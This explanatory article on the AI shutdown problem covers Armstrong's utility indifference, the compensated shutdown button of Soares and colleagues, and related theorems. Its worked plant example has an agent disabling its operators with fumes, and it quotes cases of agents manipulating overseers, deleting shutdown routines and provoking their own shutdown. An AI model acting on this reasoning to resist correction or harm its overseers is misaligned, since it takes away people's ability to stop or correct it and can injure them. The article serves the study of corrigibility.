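# Utility indifference and impact penalties as ways to cancel an AI agent's gain from removing its overseers

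## Why an agent can gain from harming the people who oversee it

Utility indifference and impact penalties are two families of proposals for building artificial intelligence (AI) agents that do not gain from getting rid of their overseers. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its overseers are the people with the authority and the means to stop or correct it. Overseers who are dead, unconscious or locked out of the control room can do neither. If the agent would achieve more of its goal without interruption, it can gain from a plan that leaves them in that condition. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adjusts the agent's goal so that it expects the same value whether or not someone stops it. An impact penalty is a deduction that grows with how much an action changes the world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*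 (2022) evaluates one such penalty, attainable utility preservation, as a way to limit side effects.

Both families start from the same model of choice. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

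An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, which averages to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the umbrella is worth 4, a soaking 2 and a dry walk without it 8, the outcomes rank the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now wins by 4.4 to 4. Utilities need not stand for pleasure or self-interest, and decision theorists today mostly read them as a measure of preference.

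Designers may give an agent the wrong utilities. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that a human overseer may need to give a corrective instruction when there are errors in a system's beliefs, objective or behavior. The bluntest such instruction is to shut down. Their example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it might receive the request and open a new chat window.

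Overseers would like an agent to be corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and sets four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems. An agent that incapacitates its programmers fails the last requirement, whatever its reason.

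### The instrumental argument for resisting shutdown

Expected-utility maximizers are not corrigible by default. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so actions that allow people to switch it off have very low utility for it, and it will act to prevent them. It doesn't need to fear death or be programmed to resist. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

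*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the argument more general. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these intermediate goals, because an agent whose final goal extends into the future can often advance that goal if it is still running then. This holds even if its designers did not make it value survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked calling such goals "drives" because the word suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and we would hardly say they have a drive to do it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is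 dead.

The argument places no limit on the means an agent can use, so it covers harming people even though none of these statements mentions it. Soares and colleagues list several means open to a sufficiently capable agent, including disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the programmers and physically keeping them from the button. Disabling the person who would press the button has the same effect on the agent's prospects.

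Predicting what a particular agent will do requires premises beyond this argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences and well-being, and that survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. The outcome depends on what the goals are and how much weight each has. Thorstad also finds the experiments on existing models too limited to establish that future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine the convergence thesis and found partial support for it. Even if an agent's basic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance, and whether its operators intervene seems to be a matter of chance.

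### A worked example

An invented example, not taken from any of the works named here, illustrates how much an agent can gain. An agent is carrying out a task in an industrial plant. A finished task is worth 100 to it and an interrupted one is worth 0. Operators watch from a control room and, if they are able to, interrupt the task with probability 0.3. One plan leaves them unharmed and has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The other plan vents fumes through the control room and disables the operators, so the agent is certain to finish.

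In version A, venting the fumes this way also saves a little time or material, worth 1. In version B, it uses more time or material, a loss of 5.

| | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version A | Harmful plan, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the agent finishes | 100 | 101 | 95 |
| Probability of interruption | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 70 | 101 | 95 |
| Advantage over the harmless plan | | 31 | 25 |
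| Direct gain | | 1 | −5 |
| Gain from removal | | 30 | 30 |

The last two rows divide the advantage by where it comes from. The gain from removal is the extra expected utility that the plan has only because it leaves the overseers unable to intervene. The direct gain is the rest, the part that would exist even if nobody were going to intervene, and it can be negative. For a plan that makes interruption impossible, the general formula is:

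advantage = direct gain + (probability of interruption × value lost to interruption)

In version A this gives 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31, and in version B it gives −5 + 0.3 × 100 = 25. When operators are this likely to step in, a maximizer would accept any loss below 30 to get rid of them. The operators need not be especially strict, since with a loss of 5 the harmful plan scores higher whenever the probability of interruption exceeds 0.05.

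Version A also illustrates Thorstad's point about the weight of an agent's other goals. If the agent counts injury to the operators as a loss, the direct gain falls. With a weight of 20 on the injury, the harmful plan still scores higher than the harmless one, by 81 to 70. With a weight of 40, the harmless plan scores higher, by 70 to 61. An agent can therefore have some concern for people and still harm them. The amount of concern needed to prevent this rises with the value of the task and with the overseers' readiness to interrupt it.

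Soares and colleagues use the same trade-off in the proof of their first theorem. They compare a default action with a manipulative one that gives up some utility but makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. The gain from manipulation is the added probability of carrying on, multiplied by the difference between the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses the button and the value of shutdown. The loss is the utility given up, multiplied by the probability that nobody would have pressed the button anyway. For version B, the gain is 0.3 × (95 − 0) = 28.5 and the loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the net gain is 25, as before. The two parts differ slightly from 30 and 5 because the proof counts the loss only in cases where the agent would have finished anyway. Both ways of dividing the sum are valid, but measuring the direct gain as if there were no overseers isolates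 what would make the plan attractive in an empty plant.

### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

The agent in version A would vent the fumes even if the plant were empty, because venting is cheaper, so the injury to the operators looks like a side effect of cutting costs. The agent in version B would never vent them in an empty plant. It accepts a cost of 5 only because the operators cannot stop the plan.

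Moral philosophers have long treated a difference like this as important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Those who think that only consequences matter reject the distinction, and many other critics doubt that anyone can draw it clearly.

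An expected-utility maximizer doesn't distinguish between intended harm and side effects unless someone writes that distinction into its utilities. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. In both versions, the plan raises the probability of finishing from 0.7 to 1, which is worth 30 whether the agent searched for a way to disable the operators or found one while looking for a cheap place to vent fumes. An engineer who reviewed version A and noticed only the saving of 1 would underestimate the plan's value to the agent by a factor of 31.

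*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, offers a formal test of whether disabling its overseers was part of an agent's reason for acting. Under the paper's first definition, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He intended to collect the money, since he would have left the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because even if it were certain to burn regardless, he would still want the fire for the insurance money.

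Suppose the operators were certain to be put out of action by something else under the harmless plan, which would then be worth 100. In version B, that is more than the 95 from venting the fumes, so by the first definition the agent vented them in order to disable the operators. In version A, 100 is still less than 101, so the first definition does not count the disabling as intended. But Ward and colleagues have a second definition for agents that act on several reasons at once, such as a donor who wants both to help people and to get the tax deduction, and who would keep the money if only one of these were on offer. Under this definition, the agent's reasons are a set of outcomes, all of them needed, that would together make the alternative just as good. In version A, these are the absence of the operators and the saving, which together bring the harmless plan up to 101. The saving alone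 brings it only to 0.7 × 101 = 70.7. The disabling was therefore one of the agent's reasons in version A as well, and by far the more important one.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a related concept that covers both versions and doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when controlling some variable is a tool for achieving utility. The test is whether it would matter to the agent if it could set that variable independently of everything else its decision affects. Here the variable is the operators' ability to intervene. In either version, switching off only that ability under the harmless plan would raise the agent's utility from 70 to 100.

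### Interruptions that carry information

So far, the operators have been treated as a random hazard with a 30% chance of stopping the agent, whatever it plans to do. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the human gives permission with a fixed probability p, regardless of the plan's merits, then waiting is worth p × U + (1 − p) × 0, where U is the value of acting. For any plan with a positive value, acting at once is better unless permission is certain. With U = 100 and p = 0.7, acting at once is worth 100 and waiting is worth 70, as in the running example before any saving or cost is included.

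The result reverses if the robot aims to produce value for the human but is unsure what that value is, and the human interrupts only when the plan would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never has an incentive to disable the switch. A variation on the plant example shows why. Suppose the finished task has a 0.7 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −100, and the operators stop exactly the bad cases. Leaving them in charge is still worth 70. Removing them is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, which is 30 less, again before any saving or cost.

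This protection depends on its premises, and human error weakens it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, when humans have bounded rationality, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so a robot that is sure of its estimates is dangerous. Soares and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that programmers can also make mistakes in the rule the agent uses to learn what people value. Their deliberately crude example is an agent instructed to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them.

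Utility indifference and impact penalties change the calculation for an agent that would lose by being interrupted, without requiring it to learn anything from the interruption. Utility indifference sets the formula's removal term to zero by ensuring that the agent loses nothing when it is interrupted. Lowering the probability of interruption to zero would also remove the term, but only by abolishing oversight. Impact penalties leave the term in place and penalize the harmful plan by more than its whole advantage. The penalty on the harmful plan must exceed the penalty on the other plan by more than 31 in version A and more than 25 in version B, because equal penalties would leave the harmful plan's advantage unchanged.

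## Armstrong's 2010 proposal to make an agent indifferent to being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motivations its makers do not fully know. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the slightest sign that it is defecting, or turning against humanity. To defect, the AI would also have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI. As with the operators in the plant example, the AI gains from putting the person out of action.

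In a technical report published by the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off and leaving its other goals unchanged. Such an AI might still defect, but seizing the detonator would make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail, and would no longer gain it anything. The AI would most likely leave the person alone, and the person could then destroy it.

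Armstrong worked through an example in an online discussion, *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* A paperclip-making AI can misbehave openly and make 1,000 paperclips before its operators blow it up, or 1,002 if the explosives fail. It can behave and make 999 paperclips, then 2 more. Or it can misbehave and disarm the explosives, with a 50% chance of losing one paperclip to the effort. The middle column below assumes the explosives always work.

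| Plan | Value to an ordinary agent | Value to an indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave, leave the explosives | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Behave | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Misbehave, disarm the explosives | 1,001.5 | 1,001.5 |

The ordinary agent disarms the explosives. The indifferent agent values a successful explosion as highly as a failed one, so it misbehaves openly and the operators can destroy it. This result requires that disarming the explosives lower the agent's utility. Otherwise, the two misbehaving plans would tie at 1,002, and the agent's tie-breaking rule would decide whether it disarmed the explosives.

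Armstrong wanted a method that works on a utility function too complicated for people to follow. The easiest way to produce indifference would be to give destruction the same utility as successful defection, but designers who knew the utility of defection could simply set it to zero or minus infinity. Commenters on his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that anyone able to inspect the function wouldn't need the method. Armstrong replied that his adjustment requires knowing only what the function is, not whether its results will be good.

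### How the adjustment works

In Armstrong's proposal, when the person presses the detonator, a device makes a random measurement, X, that returns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The explosives go off if X = 1. Because p is close to 1, the detonator almost always works.

Let u be the agent's original utility function. For any set of possible worlds S, U(S) is the average utility of the worlds in S, weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, the worlds where X = 1 form the set E1 and the worlds where X = 0 form E0. The adjusted utility function v is:

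v(world) = u(world), if X = 0 or X never takes place

v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0), if X = 1

The proof that the two branches are now equally good takes one line. Every world in E1 receives the same added constant, so the branch's average rises by that constant. Writing V for the average of v:

V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0) = V(E0)

Suppose the plant's stop button has such a device, which blocks the signal one time in a hundred. Under the harmless plan, the operators press the button with probability 0.3. If the signal gets through, the interrupted task is worth 0. If the device blocks it, assume for now that the agent finishes and gets 100. The added constant is therefore −0 + 100 = 100.

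| | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version A | Harmful plan, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value under u | 70.3 | 101 | 95 |
| Expected value under v | 100 | 101 | 95 |
| Advantage over the harmless plan under u | | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Advantage over the harmless plan under v | | 1 | −5 |

The harmful plans keep their old values because they leave nobody to press the button, so X never happens. The adjustment cancels the agent's whole gain from removing the operators, which is 29.7 here because the button fails 1% of the time. The direct gain remains, so the agent still vents the fumes in version A to save 1, but it now leaves the operators alone in version B.

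Grouping by history matters because an agent keeps learning. In one example from the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an AI values every outcome at 2 except being blown up without a backup copy, which it values at 0. If there is a 50% chance that it has a backup, being blown up is worth 1 on average and surviving is worth 2. Adding 1 to the value of every explosion makes the averages equal. But if the AI then discovers that it has no backup, being blown up is worth 1 and surviving is worth 2, so it is no longer indifferent. Armstrong's grouping separates the worlds with a backup from those without one, because they already differ before X. It adds 2 to the value of an explosion where there is no backup and nothing where there is one, so the AI remains indifferent after the discovery.

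### Acting as if the detonator never worked

Armstrong's Theorem 2.3 is that, until X takes place, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the value of p. Anything it learns before X either rules out a whole group of worlds or leaves the group intact, because the worlds in a group are identical up to that point. In each group that remains, the expected value is:

p × V(E1) + (1 − p) × V(E0) = U(E0)

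Because the probability p has dropped out, an agent with a detonator that works 99% of the time behaves like one with a detonator that never works. In the discussion *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, Armstrong stressed that the agent has no false beliefs. It knows that the explosives will probably destroy it, but its utilities make this irrelevant to its choices.

One commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested getting the same behavior by making the agent believe that X = 1 has a probability of zero. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same but thought the method unwise. A superintelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and why. It would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might act to restore its original beliefs.

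Adjusting utilities has a similar drawback when the agent can gamble. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare an agent that is convinced a coin will never land heads with one that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because it loses nothing when the bet fails. The agent with the detonator would likewise bet everything it owns on X = 0, which has a 1% chance. Soares and colleagues say that a later version of Armstrong's method also leads agents to take bad gambles.

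An indifferent agent gains nothing by provoking people into destroying it, though many worry that it would try. In the paperclip discussion, a critic imagined an AI with an 80% chance of curing cancer, for a utility of 10, and a 90% chance of getting itself blown up. The critic assumed that the explosion would also give the AI a utility of 10. Armstrong answered that the explosion would give it only the utility it would have expected if the explosives had failed, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

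An agent indifferent to the explosives also loses nothing if they detonate, so they no longer deter it. Armstrong acknowledged that this would make the agent more likely to defect openly, and suggested adding a second set of explosives to which it is not indifferent. That would restore the deterrent, but it would also give the agent a reason to disable whoever controls the second set.

The adjustment also compensates the agent for any damage that stopping it causes. Suppose that interrupting the plant agent causes a leak, which lowers u by 50, and that fitting a valve beforehand prevents the leak but lowers u by 1. Without the valve, the agent's adjusted value for being stopped is −50 + 50 + 100 = 100. With the valve, it is 99, so the agent leaves the valve off, even though fitting it would score higher on u. A commenter on *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* argued more generally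 that such an AI might start flying aircraft or running nuclear plants when it already knew that someone was about to blow it up. Armstrong replied that this was still better than letting the AI take over.

### Conditions on the random event

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that p stays constant. Armstrong and O'Rourke later called an event "unriggable" if its probability, at every point in the agent's history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. An operator's decision to press a button does not meet this definition, because the agent can persuade, deceive or kill the operator.

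In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a critic described an agent that buys a lottery ticket with an expected value of 0, which pays 99 with probability 0.01 and loses 1 otherwise. The agent also arranges for someone to kill it if the ticket loses, so it survives only if it wins. If death is worth as much as survival, the ticket then seems to be worth 99 for certain. Armstrong answered that the agent can only arrange for the detonator to be pressed. X is measured after the ticket has lost, so both branches, X = 1 and X = 0, are worth −1. The critic accepted this. The answer would fail if X were the button press itself, as it is in the later proposal by Soares and colleagues.

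Using a quantum measurement also avoids dividing by zero. U(E0) is an average, and calculating it means dividing by the probability of E0. If the agent works out in advance that X = 0 is impossible, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, yet the agent must add the result to the utility of worlds that can still happen. Armstrong warned that this could cause errors, depending on the implementation. A device that blocks the signal one time in a hundred avoids the problem by keeping both outcomes possible.

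Without the device, X could be defined as the operators' decision, with X = 1 if they press the button. The agent could then make the "stopped" branch impossible by killing the only people who could press it. That branch would have a probability of zero, and U(E1) would be undefined. A program could be written to skip the calculation in this case, since it concerns only worlds that can no longer happen. Otherwise, it would return an error or an arbitrary number as the value of killing the operators, which is the plan it is most important to evaluate correctly. With the device in place, the same plan causes no error, because X never takes place and the original utilities apply.

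Certainty that the operators will press the button causes a worse problem than certainty that they won't, because it leaves the agent's compensation undefined. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, encountered this when simulating the correction term of Soares and colleagues in a factory where people can press a button to end production of petrol cars. The simulated agent was routinely certain of the press, so the simulator needed a substitute for the undefined value, and Holtman chose zero. The agent then diverted production capacity into lobbying people to press the button later. Holtman notes that no other constant would have restored the agent's indifference.

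A reliable random device still covers only one way of stopping the agent. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* pointed out that the observer might call someone at the power plant instead. The AI would therefore appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure, and ignoring the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong replied that it might make some difference, since the AI could deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people time to react.

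The plant example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that when the device blocks the signal, the operators try something else and cut the power 80% of the time. The blocked branch is now worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the agent's compensation for being stopped also falls to 20. The harmless plan is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, while the harmful plans are worth 101 and 95. This restores 24 of the 30 that the agent originally gained by removing the operators, so it vents the fumes in both versions.

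*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes the same problem with methods of this kind. Worlds in which people try to change an AI's goals and fail are odd, because people then try again, attempt to shut it down and panic. It would be better to make the AI indifferent between people choosing to change its goals and choosing not to, which later versions of indifference attempt.

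### Indifference in an agent that rewrites itself

Arbital's web page *Utility indifference* credits Armstrong with the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem, but says the proposal did not succeed. It also says that an agent able to edit its own code would delete a shutdown routine unless its utility function favored keeping the routine.

Armstrong treats his adjustment as a filter, F, that turns u into v. Applying F again changes nothing, because v's averages for X = 1 and X = 0 are already equal and the added constant is zero. Any utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to X. When an AI redesigns itself, people who have a cruder, readable version of its new utility function can therefore check whether the two averages still match.

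Sorting worlds into groups is harder to check. People probably could not do it, and an AI would be much better at it, but Armstrong thought it potentially dangerous to give the job to a system that is also revising itself and its view of the world.

Armstrong expected an AI with a filtered utility function to replace it only with another filtered one, unless it had a special reason to consider the filter a disadvantage, such as a rival that had sworn to blow up every AI that had it. He admitted that this was an assumption. The AI might also keep the filter but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place. In version B of the plant example, the harmful plan is worth 95 and the harmless one 100. If a redesign raised the harmful plan's value to 105, the agent would vent the fumes, and checking the two branches would not reveal the problem,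 because the filter does not change utilities in worlds without X. The agent has no reason to make this change under its present utilities. But Armstrong had no proof that a self-improving AI would avoid it, and he concluded that maintaining indifference in one would take great care.

Indifference can also fail because the agent has no incentive to preserve it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found this weakness in a related method, which gives an agent a corrective reward when people switch it from one goal to another. An agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest making the correction slightly incomplete, so that the agent keeps a small stake in the new goal and the correction is more stable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still described building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

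The same question arises for any new system that the AI builds. When a commenter on *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* doubted that an AI would give its successors the same weakness, Armstrong asked why it would want them to care about something it did not care about itself. That is a reason for the AI not to make its successors resist the explosives, but it gives the AI no reason to use resources to ensure that people can stop them.

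## The compensated shutdown button and the incentives it leaves

Armstrong's detonator relies on a random device that occasionally blocks the signal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Armstrong and colleagues dropped the device and tried to make an agent indifferent to whether a shutdown button was pressed. The model is deliberately simple, and they did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real agent. They wanted utilities that give an agent no reason to resist its programmers, because they expected an agent with explicit penalties for deception to look for ways around the penalties.

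In the model, the agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did before taking a final action, a2. The agent knows how likely a press is after each a1, so it can choose a1 partly for its effect on the programmers.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal function, N, is their first attempt to state their own goals, and it may be wrong. The shutdown function, S, scores how well the agent has shut down. The problem is to combine N and S into a single function that meets five requirements:

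1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents (other systems that then act on their own) and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes N.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

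The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose S gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down after a press and less for carrying on. The agent will then shut down if somebody presses the button. But when choosing a1, it compares c with what it could get from N.

Theorem 1 covers rewards that are too low. Take an action that costs the agent some N but makes a press less likely. The agent prefers this action to its default one whenever c is below the following threshold:

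threshold = N-value of the manipulative action − (probability of no press under the default action × cost) ÷ reduction in the probability of a press

In version B of the plant example, venting the fumes reduces the agent's utility by 5 and lowers the probability of a button press from 0.3 to 0. The agent disables the operators if its utility from shutdown is less than 95 − (0.7 × 5) ÷ 0.3, or about 83.3.

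Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If c is too high, the agent will pay a cost to make a press more likely. Suppose the plant agent can set off a false alarm, which lowers the value of the finished task to 95 and raises the probability of a press to 0.9. This becomes better than the harmless plan once c exceeds about 100.8. The expected values for three fixed rewards are:

| Reward for shutdown | Harmless plan | Harmful plan, version A | Harmful plan, version B | False alarm |
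|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 101 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 90 | 97 | 101 | 95 | 90.5 |
| 104 | 101.2 | 101 | 95 | 103.1 |

In version B, any reward between 83.3 and 100.8 makes the harmless plan best. No fixed reward does so in version A, because the harmless plan beats venting the fumes only once the reward c exceeds about 103.3, and from about 101.7 upward the agent prefers the false alarm to either. Soares and colleagues note that an approximate reward may be enough when manipulation greatly reduces the agent's payoff. As that reduction gets smaller, the reward must come closer to the value of carrying on, which is 100 here. If venting the fumes and raising the alarm each reduce the payoff by only 0.1, the workable range shrinks to between about 99.7 and 100.02.

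A reward that is set correctly may also become wrong when the value of the task changes. Suppose c is 90 and a new machine raises the value of the finished task from 100 to 150. In version B, the harmful plan is then worth 145 and the harmless one 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 90 = 132, so the agent vents the fumes. If a breakdown instead cuts the value of the task to 60, the false alarm is worth 86.5 and the harmless plan 69, so the agent raises the false alarm. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent of this kind that tries to trigger its own shutdown button whenever it has a setback.

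Later work has extended these two theorems and disputed how much they matter. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. Thorstad restates one of Thornley's theorems, which does not require a fixed reward. An agent that meets its six conditions reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Five of the conditions are familiar principles of rational choice. The sixth is that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad observes that some natural responses to the theorem deny this.

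*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving an agent shutdown as its goal. Such an agent will push its off-button if it can reach it. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers will press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is "not so serious".

### The compensation term

To keep the agent indifferent as its prospects change, Soares and colleagues replace the fixed reward with one that depends on a1. Let vN(a1) be the N that the agent expects after a1 if nobody presses the button, and vS(a1) the S that it expects if somebody does. The combined function is:

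U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a1), if somebody presses it

The compensation term, f(a1), has to make the two cases equally good for every a1. That requires vS(a1) + f(a1) = vN(a1), so:

f(a1) = vN(a1) − vS(a1)

The term vN(a1) gives the agent the utility it would have received without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. Subtracting vS(a1) cancels the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. Under the harmless plan in the plant, vN is 100. The compensation is 100 if a clean stop scores 0 on S and 60 if it scores 40, so the total is 100 either way.

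The term f(a1) is the same for every a2, so it can't change which a2 is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses its final action exactly as an agent with utility function S would, which is Theorem 3. This also keeps the definition of f from being circular. Although vS depends on what the agent does after a press, and the agent makes that choice using U, which contains f, the value of f doesn't affect the choice.

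Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If p is the probability of a press after a1, the expected value of a1 is:

p × (vS(a1) + f(a1)) + (1 − p) × vN(a1) = vN(a1)

The probability of a press drops out, as it did in Armstrong's version. The agent picks the action with the highest vN and will not give up any N to make a press more or less likely. It follows (Theorem 5) that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an N-maximizer that is sure nobody will.

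*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the money in the blue box to match the red box. The player should put the whole $100 in the red box, since any money put in the blue box is wasted. The red box represents the case where the button isn't pressed, and the blue box represents the case where it is.

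An agent that acts as if a press were impossible makes terrible bets, as Armstrong's agent did with its detonator. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. A paperclip maximizer with compensation takes the bet even when a press is nearly certain. The post proves that this is a general problem for indifference. It considers two conditions on an agent's choices:

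- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another when the event happens and also better when it does not, the agent prefers it.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It sends a courier to one country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also pleads for peace so well that this country has only a 0.1 chance of winning.

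| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Once the courier's destination is settled, an agent that satisfies sane pure betting prefers to bet against that country, by 0.8 to 0.1. An agent that satisfies weak indifference prefers to change the destination to match the bet, since that saves 0.1 whoever wins. An agent that satisfies both therefore prefers each row of the table to the one above it, and the first row to the last. No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having these circular preferences. Soares and colleagues' agent satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure betting.

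Giving up sane betting may have some benefit. One commenter on the proof imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful trials or through a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to turn it off. If the chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, the sane betting condition favors the virus because it works faster.

### Harm that still pays

With compensation, the plans in the plant have the same values as under Armstrong's device. The harmless plan is worth 100, and the harmful one is worth 101 in version A and 95 in version B. The false alarm is worth 95. Indifference cancels the agent's entire gain of 30 from removing the operators, but the agent still chooses the harmful plan if it brings any direct gain, however small, such as the saving of 1 in version A.

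Compensation does make such harm much easier to prevent by other means. An ordinary agent in version A spares the operators only if it counts injuring them as a loss of more than 31. With compensation, any loss above 1 is enough. Compensation therefore helps designers a great deal if they manage to put even a modest concern for people into N, but they cannot be sure they have done so, since N is the function that may contain mistakes.

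The commenter V_V made a similar point under *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), Soares's announcement of the paper. Suppose that people press the shutdown button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and that the agent wants paperclips. The agent may take the arm apart for the metal, leaving nobody able to press the button, even though it has no interest in avoiding shutdown. Soares replied that Theorem 6, on preserving shutdown, describes exactly this problem. V_V answered that the paper's discussion there is about building other agents, whereas an agent can block the button without building anything. V_V added that the agent isn't safe even if N is indifferent to the manipulation, since nothing then counts against the manipulation.

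Carey and Everitt constructed a case in which the agent damages the overseer's judgment. A human operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and asks for it exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them. Manipulation brings the agent a separate reward, so an indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever the operator asks. But the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that they need. Even though the agent always obeys, the outcome is worth −1/4 to the human on average, while shutting down would have been worth 0.

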